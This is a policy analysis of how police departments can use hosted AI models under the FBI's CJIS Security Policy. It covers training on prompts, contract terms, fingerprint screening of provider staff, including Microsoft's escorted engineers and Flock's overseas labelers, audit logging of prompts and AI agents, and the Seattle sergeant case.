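Whether OpenAI trains on data by default depends on the type of account. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says the company trains on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. Its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says that by default it doesn't use inputs or outputs from ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT's education and healthcare versions or the API to train or improve its models. API customers can choose to share data through a setting in their dashboard.

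That setting matters to a department that buys report-writing software, because the API customer is the software firm. The firm could turn on data sharing without the department knowing, unless their contract forbids it.

Other large providers made a similar distinction between consumer and institutional services in 2025. That August, Anthropic began asking people with personal Claude accounts to choose whether their chats could train its models, but the change didn't apply to its commercial and government services. Google and Microsoft let users of their consumer chatbots turn training off, while their cloud terms ruled out training general models on customers' data without permission. Terms like these can change at short notice, so a department should keep a dated copy of the ones it accepted.

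An opt-out on a personal account is a poor safeguard for police data. The department can't see the setting, and the officer may have opted out only after using the chatbot for a year. Opting out doesn't remove anything from a model that has already trained on the officer's chats. Wei and colleagues tested three methods for making a model forget selected biographies and book passages. None removed the targets without also damaging similar material the model was supposed to keep.

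### Testing what agencies tell their staff

The San Diego Police Department's June 2026 order tells officers that anything they enter into an AI model becomes public, because models "ingest information into a database" to learn and may later include it in answers to other users. Montgomery County's bulletin warns that sensitive information sent to an AI tool becomes part of the model, and that the tool's developers may view it.

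| Claim | Personal account, training on | Personal account, opted out | Enterprise account or API, default terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company stores what you type | True | True | Usually true, within the contract's limits |
| Its staff may read it | True | True, for instance in abuse review | Possible, depending on the contract |
| It becomes part of the model | Possible | False | False, unless someone opts in |
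| Another user may receive it from the model | Possible but unlikely | False | False, unless someone opts in |
| It becomes public | False | False | False |

Montgomery County Police are right that developers may see prompts, and this is a bigger danger than training. They also claim that a prompt becomes part of the model, but they don't account for the choice of account, the selection of training data or the limits on what a model can retain. Their bulletin mentions documented cases of models repeating sensitive information from users but doesn't identify any.

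The San Diego Police Department's description mixes up storage and training. Providers keep conversations in databases, but other users can't search a model's weights like a database. The word "public" could also mislead officers about the rules. Pasting a criminal history into ChatGPT without authorization isn't a lawful release, so the record is still criminal history, and the next officer who handles it must still protect it.

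The exaggeration may do harm, because an officer who finds the setting that turns off training could reasonably think the problem is solved. A more accurate warning would be: "Anything you type into an unapproved chatbot leaves our control, and we can't get it back. The company may keep it and its staff may read it, whatever your settings. If training is on, it may also end up in a model."

### What the existing rules already forbid

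The CJIS Security Policy doesn't mention training models on criminal justice information (CJI), but several of its rules apply. The clearest one limits the purposes for which criminal history and the restricted files may be used. That rule bars training a commercial model on these records, even if no person reads them and the model never repeats them.

The rules on unrestricted files are weaker. They forbid agencies to disseminate information from these files commercially, so it matters whether training counts as dissemination. Consider a stolen-truck entry with the owner's name:

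- If the provider's staff or contractors read the entry while preparing the training data, someone outside the agency has received it. That is disclosure in the ordinary sense.
- If software processes the entry and nobody reads it, the provider has used the information but arguably hasn't passed it on.
- If the provider then sells access to a model that can reproduce the entry, it is distributing the information commercially. If the model can't reproduce it, the argument is much harder to make.

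Copyright cases raise a similar question about whether a model holds a copy of its training data. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court has held that text memorized in a model can be an infringing copy, though the ruling was under appeal when they wrote in January 2026. In the VaultGemma report, Google denies that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy. A department shouldn't have to win that argument if the company has signed the Security Addendum, which limits the company to the agency's purposes and so rules out training, whether or not training counts as disclosure.

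Version 6.0 of the FBI's CJIS Security Policy addresses providers' commercial interests most directly in a clause on metadata. The clause bars any cloud provider or "other associated entity" from using metadata derived from unencrypted criminal justice information (CJI) for advertising or other commercial purposes. It appears under both data in transit and data at rest, and it already carries penalties.

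A hosted model produces a lot of such metadata, including topic labels, abuse scores and summaries of what users ask for. A provider that used the scores from police prompts to improve an abuse filter it sells would probably break the clause. It could argue that preventing misuse is a safety purpose, but that argument is weaker when the filter is part of a paid product.

The clause covers only metadata, so the ban on commercial use of CJI itself has to come from the purpose limits. A model's weights would count as "metadata derived from CJI" only under a very broad reading of "metadata", and an agency shouldn't rely on that reading.

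Under a newer requirement, agencies must minimize personal information in "research, testing, or training" by anonymizing it or using synthetic data. "Training" here may well mean staff courses, for which an agency would want made-up records, rather than AI model training. The requirement is low priority and carries no penalties until October 2027. Because it requires only minimization, a provider could cite it to support training models on police reports with the names removed.

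### A contract clause in plain words

A promise not to "train on your data" is too vague. A lawyer could adapt this fuller draft: "Agency data" means everything the department sends, everything the model returns, and anything made from either, including scores, summaries, ratings and versions with the names removed.

1. **Training.** The company will not use agency data to train or improve any model. This includes training one model on another model's answers to the department's prompts.
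2. **Evaluation.** The company will not use agency data to test or compare models, or show it to people for rating, unless the department asks for that particular test in writing.
3. **Safety classifiers.** The company may run software on agency data to detect misuse. It will not use agency data to train or adjust that software.
4. **Fine-tuned models.** If the department asks for a model fine-tuned on agency data, only the department may use it. The company will protect the weights as it protects the data, and will delete both when the contract ends.
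5. **Subcontractors.** The company will bind every other company that handles agency data to these terms. Neither it nor they will turn on any setting that shares agency data for training.

The definition of agency data should cover "de-identified" data, because software firms tend to reserve the right to use it, and removing names often leaves people identifiable. It should also cover ratings, because some services treat a conversation as a contribution to training when a user clicks a thumbs-up. The department should ask the firm to remove the rating buttons.

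The evaluation term exists because test data tends to spread. A provider's engineers copy it, outside raters read it, and a later team may add it to a training set without knowing its source. The exception lets the department test a replacement model on its own old reports before accepting it.

Providers will resist the term on safety classifiers most. They need realistic examples of violent and sexual text to train filters that don't block police work by mistake, and police prompts would be ideal. A department could offer synthetic reports instead. The fourth term treats the weights as sensitive because of the hospital results, and a firm that serves fifty departments with one fine-tuned model won't be able to accept it. That firm should fine-tune on synthetic reports, or skip fine-tuning and put formatting instructions in the prompt.

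A small department that accepts a free license probably can't negotiate any of this, but a state CJIS office or a purchasing cooperative could negotiate it once for everyone.

Testing a model won't show whether the company kept agency data out of its training. A department could plant an invented name in its prompts and ask later models about it, but Hubble suggests that a single planted text would leave almost no trace. As Cooper and colleagues point out, failing to extract a text is no evidence that the model didn't memorize it. The department needs the company's records of the account's sharing settings, with the dates of any changes, and of the sources used for each fine-tuned model. If those records show that agency data went into training, the contract should require the company to stop offering that model until it has retrained it without the data. A provider of a model with millions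 of users would never agree to that, so the realistic remedies against the largest companies are quick notice, damages and the right to end the contract.

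## Screening the people who can see agency prompts

A ban on training on prompts doesn't stop a provider's employees from reading them for other reasons, such as fixing a fault or investigating misuse. If a prompt contains criminal justice information (CJI), the agency has to know who those employees are and check their fingerprints before they get access. This is manageable with a local software firm that has a dozen technicians, but much harder with a provider that serves millions of customers from shared machines and employs people in several countries.

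### What the FBI requires for each person

Under the FBI's screening rule, the agency uses a person's fingerprints to search the criminal records of the person's home state, and then the national records. If the agency is in a different state, it searches its own state's records too. A federal law, or a state law approved by the FBI, must authorize the national search. The rule already carries penalties, and the cloud matrix makes the agency responsible for screening under every type of cloud service, so a model company's own background checks can't replace the agency's.

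A felony conviction normally bars a person from access, although the agency can ask the state for an exception if the offense was long ago and not too serious. State officials have more discretion over misdemeanors and over arrests that didn't lead to a conviction. A contractor's employee with any criminal record can't get access until the record is reviewed. The FBI recommends rescreening but doesn't require it, so a clean result may be years old.

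The screening rule assumes that the person lives in a US state, though it doesn't require US citizenship. An abuse reviewer in Manila has no home state whose records can be searched, and the national search would turn up little about someone who has never lived in the United States. The rule also exempts agencies that have no legal authority to fingerprint staff who see criminal history, until they get that authority. A civil agency such as a child protection office might use this exemption and would then be sending criminal history to people nobody had checked.

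The agency also has to record the name, date of birth, Social Security number, and dates of fingerprinting, clearance and training for each contractor employee who accesses the system. It must keep a list of everyone authorized for "unescorted access to unencrypted CJI" and give the state a copy on request. The contractor must report within 24 hours when someone with system privileges leaves or changes jobs. Large providers often move engineers between teams, so a sheriff with ten deputies could get more notices about the provider's employees than about his own.

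Contractor employees need training before they see CJI. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin* (2026) lists the topics by role. Ordinary users learn about topics such as passwords, encryption and personal devices, while people who run the systems also study software updates and backups. Version 6.1 again lets a state accept training records from another agency, which the rewritten policy had stopped allowing. A state that does this takes the risk that the training missed a local requirement. The bulletin lists no similar change for fingerprint checks.

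Each employee then signs the certification page of the Security Addendum, which H.C. van Pelt reproduces in *Twenty-Eight*, a critical article about the camera company Flock Safety. The employee certifies that they are familiar with the addendum, the operating manual for the national crime database, the whole CJIS Security Policy and the federal regulations on criminal history, and accepts that misuse can lead to prosecution. These are heavy requirements for an abuse reviewer who might open three police prompts a year.

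People who could access unencrypted criminal justice information (CJI) need this screening even if they never do. Version 5.9.5 of the policy, which van Pelt quotes, covered anyone with the "ability, right, or privilege to view, modify, or make use of unencrypted CJI". Version 6.0 rewrote the personnel section but kept the list of people with unescorted access.

Many providers complicate screening by giving engineers access only for a few hours at a time, when they have a reason. Read strictly, the screening requirement covers everyone who could be granted that access. A looser reading would let the provider screen an engineer just before granting access, but then a serious fault might wait weeks for the fingerprint results. In practice the provider has to decide in advance which engineers are eligible to work on police systems, and screen all of them.

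### Who at a provider might read a prompt

Five groups are likely to have access, and each needs a different remedy.

| Group | When they would see a police prompt | What would keep it from them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse reviewers | Software flags it as possible misuse | Zero data retention, or a review that the department or its vendor carries out |
| Support engineers | A user reports a bad answer or a fault | A rule that the department reports faults using made-up text |
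| System administrators | They inspect a machine's memory, logs or crash files | Logs without content, and hardware that hides the memory |
| Data labelers | The company picks conversations for people to rate | A contract that bans training and evaluation on agency data |
| Subcontractors | They do any of these jobs for the provider | The same terms, with every company named |

Departments tend to overlook support engineers because the department itself gives them access to its prompts. An officer who clicks "report a problem" may attach the whole conversation, and an engineer then has to open it to see what went wrong. A department can prevent most of this by training officers and asking the vendor to remove the button.

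Companies disclose more about where their government support staff work than about who reviews prompts. In July 2025 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, asked large cloud companies whether they used people in China to support federal customers:

- Amazon said it doesn't use personnel in China to support federal contracts.
- Google said that staff who meet the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements support its sensitive systems.
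- Oracle said it uses no Chinese support for federal customers.

Amazon's and Oracle's answers cover federal work, so a city police department can't rely on them without asking again. They also exclude engineers in only one country. Either company could use an engineer in Ireland or India without contradicting its answer, and that engineer would be difficult to screen under the FBI's rule.

Google and Microsoft add further staff screening for CJI. Google's CJIS package provides background-checked support staff, and Azure Government uses fingerprinted staff. A department that uses Claude through Amazon or Google should direct most of its staffing questions to the cloud company, which runs the machines.

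OpenAI has described when its staff may read customers' content, for instance when its software flags a severe risk. The description doesn't cover where the reviewers live or whether they have been fingerprinted. The department should ask any company that reviews prompts itself how many reviewers it has, who employs them and what country they are in. If the sales team can't find out, the department should assume that nobody has screened the reviewers.

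### Screening people or hiding the text

An agency can comply by screening everyone who could read its criminal justice information (CJI), or by arranging the service so that the provider's staff can't read it. If the agency holds the encryption keys, it can keep staff from reading stored files, but not a prompt while the model is processing it.

Confidential computing keeps administrators out of the machine's memory, but not the engineers who write the software that runs there. So a few people always need screening, or at least close supervision.

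Hiding prompts from the provider's staff also means giving up services that depend on people reading them. Reviewers can't tell whether a flagged prompt about making a pipe bomb came from a detective or a bomber, and engineers can't reproduce a fault that only one report triggers. A provider may reasonably refuse to run a powerful model under those conditions. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing partly solves this by showing its staff only the type and severity of a problem, but someone at the department or its vendor then has to look into the alerts.

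For most departments, letting a small group of screened staff in a government cloud see the text is more realistic than hiding it completely. Departments should still encrypt stored drafts with keys they hold themselves.

### Microsoft's escorted engineers

The FBI's list covers only *unescorted* access, so an unscreened engineer can work on a system while a screened escort supervises. For maintenance work, the FBI requires the escort to have "technical competence" as well as authorization. This is a zero-cycle requirement, so an agency with an unqualified escort won't face penalties for it until October 2027. The cloud matrix still has "TBD" for whether the agency or the provider can supply the escort.

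Microsoft used escorts in Defense Department clouds for nearly a decade. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, and Microsoft relies on engineers around the world. In its July 2025 investigation, ProPublica described how a typical repair worked:

1. An engineer in China filed a ticket to take on the job.
2. A "digital escort" in the United States, who had a security clearance, picked up the ticket and joined the engineer on a video call.
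3. The engineer sent the escort commands to run.
4. The escort entered them into the government's cloud, often without understanding what they did.

One of Microsoft's contractors advertised escort jobs starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a clearance, and technical skills were "nice to have". An escort on the contractor's team of about 50 told ProPublica that the team handled hundreds of sessions a month with engineers in China. The escort said that a harmful command would certainly be caught, but perhaps not before it had done damage.

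Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He argued that the escorted engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that escorting at least provided a recording and a witness. ProPublica didn't identify any attack made this way, though such an attack would be hard to detect.

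Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems and that it trained escorts to protect sensitive data. It also said that an employee in the United States reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox. The contractor, Insight Global, said it assessed candidates' technical skills and trained them. Indy Crowley, who helped Microsoft win over federal officials, told ProPublica that hiring only US citizens would have made moving to the cloud prohibitively expensive for the government.

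Crowley's cost argument is serious, and it probably applies even more to hosted models, because fewer people know how to repair the software that runs them. But it supports paying escorts who understand the work. Microsoft's escorts had passed a government clearance, which is stricter than a fingerprint search, and many still couldn't judge the commands they were running.

The case closest to police work came a week later, when ProPublica found that Microsoft had used the same arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments used. According to a 2022 report, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used this cloud to support its criminal and civil investigations. ProPublica didn't report whether any of that material was CJI. The cloud had FedRAMP Moderate authorization, so a department can't infer from FedRAMP status that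 only screened people work on a service.

Microsoft's disclosure of the escorts was also a problem. The company said it had described them in the documents it submitted for authorization, but ProPublica then obtained a security plan, given by Microsoft to the Defense Department, that did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers. ProPublica later reported that Microsoft declined to comment on the omissions. If the Pentagon's reviewers missed this arrangement for years, a city's IT manager is unlikely to find a similar one in a vendor's paperwork and will have to ask the vendor directly.

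Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds in July 2025 and said it was taking similar steps for Government Community Cloud customers. It declined to tell ProPublica whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over, or whether it would keep using escorts. In September the Defense Department changed its own rules, as ProPublica reported:

- Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may work on its cloud systems.
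- Escorts must be technically qualified in the system they are giving access to.
- Logs must identify both the escort and the escorted engineer, including country of origin, and record the commands they ran.

These rules bind companies that sell cloud services to the Pentagon, but a police department could copy the last two into its own contract. It should also ask whom a company includes when it promises that everyone who "might see" CJI has passed fingerprint checks. The company may be leaving out escorted engineers, reasoning that they only send commands.

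That theory works better for storage than for a hosted model. An escort can move files or restart a server without opening a file. But if the model garbles one kind of police report, someone has to look at such a report, and an engineer watching the escort's screen would read it too. The escort can end the session, but by then the engineer has seen the suspect's name. Escorts should therefore handle only faults that engineers can fix without displaying prompts, and the department should supply made-up reports for diagnosing the rest.

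### Flock's overseas labelers

Flock Safety sells license plate readers and AI cameras that police use in thousands of US communities. According to 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* (December 2025), Flock used workers in the Philippines, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, to review and categorize camera footage. The footage included people and vehicles in the United States, and the labels helped train Flock's software. Flock had accidentally exposed the workers' training guides and an online panel that tracked their output.

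The labelers may not have broken the CJIS rules, because a plate, time and place with no name attached probably isn't CJI. If so, the fingerprint requirement never applied to them. Van Pelt argues that Flock can't claim both that the footage isn't CJI and that it's confidential, because footage that isn't CJI would be a public record in most states. That doesn't necessarily follow, since a state can keep camera footage confidential under its own laws whether or not the FBI's policy covers it. But van Pelt is right that a city can't assume the CJIS rules protect everything its police cameras record.

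Flock's FAQ page promised customers that "nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage", according to van Pelt. A company could try to defend such a promise by arguing that freelancers aren't "from" the company. A contract should therefore mention contractors and freelancers explicitly, and cover access for testing, sales and training as well as monitoring.

In Dunwoody, Georgia, city access logs included cameras at a community center's pool and in its children's gymnastics room, and 404 Media reported that Flock had used the city's cameras in sales demonstrations. Flock agreed to stop doing so, and the city renewed its contract. The Berkeley, California, Commission on Labor's *Public Safety Technology (Flock Safety contract)* (2026) urged the city council to pause the city's use of Flock over the labelers' pay and working conditions, a separate concern from who could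 see the footage.

Story County, Iowa, released a list of 28 Flock employees who had signed the Security Addendum's certification as of December 2025. Van Pelt finds so short a list implausible and notes that it includes a designer but not the security chief who witnessed the signatures. The readable first names run alphabetically from Aaron to Clinton, so the county most likely released only the start of a longer list. That would also explain why the security chief, whose first name begins with R, is missing. Even so, a county with only this list can't tell who has access to its data. It should get the complete list with job titles and ask why anyone in design or sales is on it.

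Van Pelt also points out that the certification refers to a particular contract. Some states let a vendor's employees certify once with the state, but elsewhere each employee has to sign for every contract. Flock reports roughly 6,000 government customers, so 28 people would have to sign about 168,000 times in total if no state let them certify just once.

### Counting the people

Suppose a department with 25 officers wants a report-writing tool. The numbers below are invented, but they show how much the design affects the number of outsiders the department has to screen. In the ordinary enterprise service, a software firm sends prompts to a model company that rents machines from a cloud company. In the government cloud, the cloud company runs the model itself under zero data retention, so there is no abuse log for anyone to review. The third design adds confidential machines and department-held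 keys.

| People who could read a prompt | Enterprise service | Government cloud | Confidential machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software firm's engineers | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Abuse reviewers | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Support engineers | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| Model company's administrators | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud company's administrators | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| **Total** | **240** | **50** | **3** |

The three engineers in the last column write the program that runs inside the protected memory, so they could make it save prompts. The zeros below them are correct only if the hardware works as advertised and someone checks each software update.

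If all these people live outside the department's state, each needs three record searches: one in their home state, one in the department's state and one national. The enterprise service would require 720 searches, which a department of 25 officers would struggle to arrange. The government cloud would require 150, although the state may already have screened those employees, and the confidential machines would require nine.

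The work multiplies when the company sells to police in all 50 states and each state runs its own process. An employee who lives in one of those states needs two searches there and three in each of the other 49, which makes 149. If the states shared the national and home-state results, the same employee would need 51. At an invented price of $20 a search, the totals are:

| | Enterprise service | Government cloud | Confidential machines |
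| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searches, each state on its own | 35,760 | 7,450 | 447 |
| Cost | $715,200 | $149,000 | $8,940 |
| Searches, with shared results | 12,240 | 2,550 | 153 |
| Cost | $244,800 | $51,000 | $3,060 |

A large AI company could easily pay even the highest of these bills. Staff turnover is a bigger problem. If a quarter of the 240 people leave each year, the company has to put 60 replacements through 50 processes, and none of them can work on a machine that serves all 50 states until every state has approved them. States can also disagree about the same person, because officials have discretion over misdemeanors and old arrests. An engineer whom Ohio accepts and Utah rejects can't work on machines that handle Utah's prompts.

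Screening the people who can see agency prompts favors companies that keep police work on separate machines with a small, stable staff. It also makes entering the market harder for new model companies, even those with good security.

States could remove most of the duplication. They may already share audits of a contractor's facilities, and version 6.1 lets them accept each other's training records. Sharing fingerprint results is harder because each state runs national searches under its own law, and some of those laws may not allow it to pass the results to another state. Under a more modest arrangement, one state would certify that it had run the national and home-state searches and found nothing. The other states would then search only their own records, which would cut the number of searches by about two-thirds. They would need to review the full record only for the few people who had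 one.

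## Logging what was sent, by whom and to which model

Fingerprint checks cover the provider's employees, but a department needs a log to find out what its own staff sent to a model. The CJIS Security Policy has detailed logging rules, and the main ones already carry penalties. However, the FBI designed the rules around log-ins, files and database queries, so a department can follow them and still not know what an officer typed into a chatbot.

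### What the FBI's logging rules require

Under the FBI's rules, each audit record, or log entry for an event on a system, must establish the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the people or things involved. It must also give the length of the session, the source and destination addresses, any file name, and the number of bytes sent and received.

Departments must log every attempt to sign in, to use permissions on a file, to change a password, or to read, alter or destroy the log itself. They must also log what administrators do. They have to justify their choice of events and review it every year. Four further duties apply to the records:

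- Someone must review them every week for inappropriate or unusual activity.
- If logging fails, the responsible staff must get an alert within one hour, restart it and check that it works.
- The department must protect the records from unauthorized access, changes and deletion.
- It must keep them for at least a year, and longer if an investigation or another law requires it.

Under the cloud matrix, the provider of a finished application such as a chatbot can create and store the records, but the provider and the department share the weekly review. The provider may not keep the records long enough. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* lists a 30-day storage period for the logs that business customers can download. Microsoft keeps logs of other companies' AI apps for 180 days, and only for customers who pay extra. A department using either service has to copy the records to its own storage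 continuously to meet the one-year rule.

Two extra logging rules apply to criminal history. A log of queries to the Interstate Identification Index must name the operator, the agency authorized to receive the record, the person who asked for it and anyone who received it afterwards. The department must also log each release of criminal history to another authorized agency outside its main exchange agreements. It doesn't have to log a similar release of other criminal justice information (CJI).

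A prompt to a contracted provider probably doesn't belong in the release log, because the provider is working for the department and isn't another agency. But if an officer has a model draft an email to a sheriff in another state, and the draft mentions the suspect's 2019 arrest, sending that email may well be a release that the department has to log. The chat service won't have a record that the officer sent it, so the officer has to make the entry.

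### What a chat leaves in the log

Suppose the officer who arrested Carl Voss pastes the arrest report into a chatbot from a patrol car. An audit record that meets the FBI's rules might look like this:

| Required detail | What the record shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | The officer's account | Whether a colleague was using the unlocked laptop |
| Time and duration | 2:47 a.m., six minutes | How many prompts the officer sent |
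| Addresses | From the laptop to the chatbot's website | Which model answered |
| Bytes | 9,400 sent, 7,100 received | What the text said |
| File name | Blank, because the officer pasted the text | Which report it came from |
| Outcome | Success | Whether the answer was accurate |

A thousand words of English take up about 6,000 bytes, so a reviewer can use the byte count to tell a short question from a pasted case file, but not a press release from a criminal history of the same length.

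The FBI's list of events that departments must log doesn't mention prompts. A broader clause requires agencies to identify events "sufficient to establish what occurred", along with transactions such as database queries. A prompt containing CJI fits that description, but an auditor could accept a log that omits it. A department should therefore add "prompt sent" to its own list at the annual review.

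The California Penal Code requires a police report to name the AI program but not the model version. If a report from March contains an invented fact, the department may need to know which version wrote it, and the provider may have replaced that version by June.

Files that the software retrieves can matter more than the prompt. The prompt "What do we have on the feed store?" contains nothing sensitive, but an assistant connected to the department's files might answer it by opening a witness's statement. Microsoft's audit records for Copilot include references to the files it used, but not always the conversation. For agents built with Copilot Studio, the audit log contains only an identifier for the transcript, and a separate tool tries to retrieve the text. A department should check that its investigators can open both the audit log and the transcripts.

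Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the audit trail of a tool that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. The trail records the user's name, the IP address, the recordings used, the type of incident, the level of charges and whether there was an arrest. If a department has blocked the tool for felonies, the trail can expose an officer who changes "felony" to "misdemeanor" to get a draft, because it records both requests.

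Officers can also type or dictate extra details for the draft. The log records that they did so, but Axon doesn't store the words. If an officer typed in the 2019 arrest from the FBI index, the log would show only that the officer had typed something.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that departments couldn't export a list of officers who had used Draft One, Axon's AI report-writing tool, and that the tool didn't save first drafts. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, closed a records request because they couldn't identify their AI-written reports. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office found more than 3,000 of its own with a keyword search because it required a disclosure sentence in each report written with AI. Axon told a Colorado department that it internally tracked which reports used the tool.

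Axon has since fixed part of this problem. Its 2026 guide describes a usage report covering all officers and an option to keep original drafts, though that option is off by default. A department should ask any vendor what logs the vendor keeps for itself, and require access to them in the contract.

### When an AI agent does the work

An AI agent is a model that can take actions with little or no supervision. Suppose a detective asks one to write the prosecutor a summary on Voss. The agent searches the records system, opens six reports, queries the criminal history index, writes the summary and emails it, all in forty seconds. If it works through the detective's account, the log attributes all of these actions to the detective.

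The FBI's rules partly cover software like this. They limit access for "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as for users, and they require audit records to identify any "objects/entities" involved in an event. A department can therefore give the agent its own identity in the log and link it to the detective. The log should record each action separately, including the instruction the agent sent, the result, and whether the detective approved it.

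The index log must also name an operator. The FBI's training rules define a general user as "a user, but not a process", which suggests the operator has to be a person. It is safest for the AI agent to prepare the query and the detective to submit it, because the detective may later have to give a reason for it.

Logs of AI systems can also omit events without anyone noticing. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) found that Microsoft failed to log some changes to agents' settings in 2025 and still did not reliably log two kinds of change in March 2026. *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (OECD, 2025) reports that another flaw let people access files through Copilot without leaving a record, and that Microsoft fixed it without telling customers.

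The FBI's one-hour alert would probably not have caught either problem, because logging was still running and only some events were missing. A department can test for missing events each week by sending a harmless prompt, changing one agent setting, and checking that both appear in the log.

### The Seattle sergeant

A misconduct case in Seattle depended on what an officer had typed into ChatGPT, but the investigators had no record of it. *Closed Case Summary* (Glenn, 2025), by the interim director of the city's Office of Police Accountability, describes how the office handled case 2024OPA-0333. In August 2024, a sergeant complained that another sergeant was using AI to draft emails and Blue Team reports, which are internal reports on matters such as the use of force. The complaint also accused him of recording his hours wrongly and rudely ordering an officer to leave a workstation.

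The accused sergeant admitted using ChatGPT, Grammarly and Google AI on department computers. He said he was dyslexic and used them for grammar, punctuation and tone. He hadn't asked the city's IT department about them and wasn't sure whether the city had approved them. He denied ever entering sensitive information and said he ran a generic version of the text through the program, then added names and dates of birth himself. He gave investigators one report as a sample, with a note explaining this method.

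The complainant said he had seen the sergeant put paragraphs into ChatGPT and copy the output into a report. He thought the text included sensitive information. Two other officers confirmed that the sergeant used ChatGPT or talked about using it for reports. One didn't know what information he had entered, and the other mentioned only the department's manual, which is public.

The office asked the city's IT staff to scan the sergeant's computers for visits to AI websites. On January 7, 2025, they reported finding none on eight computers and having difficulty connecting to three others. The summary includes no later result for those three. On January 16, the city's Office of Inspector General certified the investigation as thorough, timely and objective.

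The scan is hard to reconcile with the sergeant's admission. Either he used AI only on the three computers that IT had trouble reaching, or the scan missed some of his visits. The results came nearly five months after the complaint, and browsing records can expire or be cleared in that time. So the eight clean results are poor evidence of how he used AI.

Glenn closed the case on February 21, 2025. She found insufficient evidence that the sergeant had entered confidential information, which the city's AI policy forbids unless suitable protections are in place. Her finding on AI was "Not Sustained – Management Action", and she recommended that the department write an AI policy. She didn't sustain the other two allegations either. Her analysis covered the city's rules on reviewing AI output, crediting the program and protecting confidential data, but not its rule on using approved software.

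Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) overstated a finding of insufficient evidence by describing the sergeant as cleared of wrongdoing. The finding is also bad for the sergeant, because if he was telling the truth, a log of his prompts could have proved it.

The investigators had much better records of the sergeant's movements than of his prompts, for which they had only his word and a colleague's impression. To check his hours on July 8, 2024, they used door-card records, dispatch log-ins, photographs of a parking lot and a text message in which he said he had Covid. These showed convincingly that he was off sick.

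In April 2025 the Seattle Office of Police Accountability (2025) recommended that the police chief adopt an AI policy and consider mandatory disclosure if the department adopted report-writing software. Barnes (2025), the chief, replied in July that a new work group was developing a policy and that the department had no plans to adopt such software.

A similar gap appeared the following year. *SPD's Chief Spokesperson Asked AI for Help with Interview Prep* (Barnett, 2026) describes a request for records of all generative AI use by the chief, his staff and the communications team over nine months. The department released seven documents, all from its communications director, who had used ChatGPT and Perplexity without city approval. It said these covered all AI use by the director and the rest of the communications team. But two of the documents were AI-written texts without their prompts,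 so the record was incomplete.

The mayor's office told Barnett that the city now blocks unapproved AI software on its devices. This should keep such tools off city computers, but it doesn't show what staff type into them on their own phones. It was unclear whether the communications director had used a city computer.

### The prompt log as a second store of CJI

A full log of prompts might have settled the Seattle case, but it would also be dangerous to keep. If 200 officers each sent 15 prompts a day, a year's log would hold about 1.1 million prompts. If the department allows CJI in prompts, the log would contain suspects' criminal histories, victims' names and detectives' unproven theories, searchable in one place. Every rule on encryption, location and staff screening would apply to the log.

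The FBI tells agencies to limit personal information in audit records to the minimum the purpose requires. That rule carries no penalties until October 2027, but the limit on storing criminal history for long periods already carries them. A department that keeps every prompt for a year to satisfy the retention rule may therefore break the limit on criminal history storage.

The department should store the audit record separately from the text. The audit record does not need to include a suspect's name, and the department can keep it for a year or more. The text can be encrypted and kept for a shorter time, perhaps 90 days. Access to the text should require approval from two people, such as the head of IT and an internal affairs supervisor, and should create its own audit record. Where state law treats prompts as public records or part of a case file, the department must keep them as long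 as that law requires.

Keeping prompts for 90 days would probably have been enough in Seattle if the department had stopped deleting them as soon as it received the complaint. It would then have had every prompt since mid-May 2024.

After deleting the text, a department can keep a digital fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the text. The same text always produces the same code, and changing even one comma produces a different one. If an officer later hands over a prompt, the department can check that it matches what the officer sent. The fingerprint only supplements the text store, because it can't show what an officer wrote if nobody has the original. The calculation should include a secret key. Otherwise, someone could guess a short prompt, such as "Does Carl Voss have a warrant?", and check the guess against the code.

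Some vendors and departments prefer to keep no text. An Axon product manager quoted by EFF said the company didn't store original drafts because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. He added that this left no extra copies in circulation.

The second reason is a good one for deleting text on a schedule, but the first is a bad reason for a police force to delete anything. A defense lawyer should see a prompt in which an officer asks for a more convincing reason for a search. The department should therefore suspend scheduled deletion of any prompt connected with a complaint, a prosecution or a lawsuit.

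### Reviewing 21,000 prompts a week

Those 200 officers would send 21,000 prompts a week. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each prompt, reading all of them would take 700 hours, which is full-time work for more than seventeen people. A 1% sample would be 210 prompts and take seven hours.

Seven hours a week is manageable, but the sample would miss most misuse. If an officer pastes a criminal history into the wrong tool ten times in a week, the chance that the sample includes any of those prompts is just under 10%. It would take 69 times for the chance to reach 50%. Random sampling is useful for estimating how common a problem is and for reminding staff that their prompts might be reviewed.

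Software can check every prompt. Microsoft describes a tool that captures prompts and responses and picks out types of sensitive information in them. The amount of work this creates depends mostly on how often it is wrong. Suppose that 105 of the 21,000 prompts break the rules and the software catches 90% of them. These figures are invented:

| Method | Prompts to read | Hours a week | Violations found |
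| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% random sample | 210 | 7 | About 1 |
| Software that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts | About 512 | 17 | About 95 |
| Software that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts | About 199 | 7 | About 95 |

The better software finds about ninety times as many violations as the sample for the same seven hours. At the higher error rate, more than four in five flags are false alarms, and a reviewer who keeps opening harmless prompts will soon stop reading them carefully. The department should test the software on its own old reports before relying on it.

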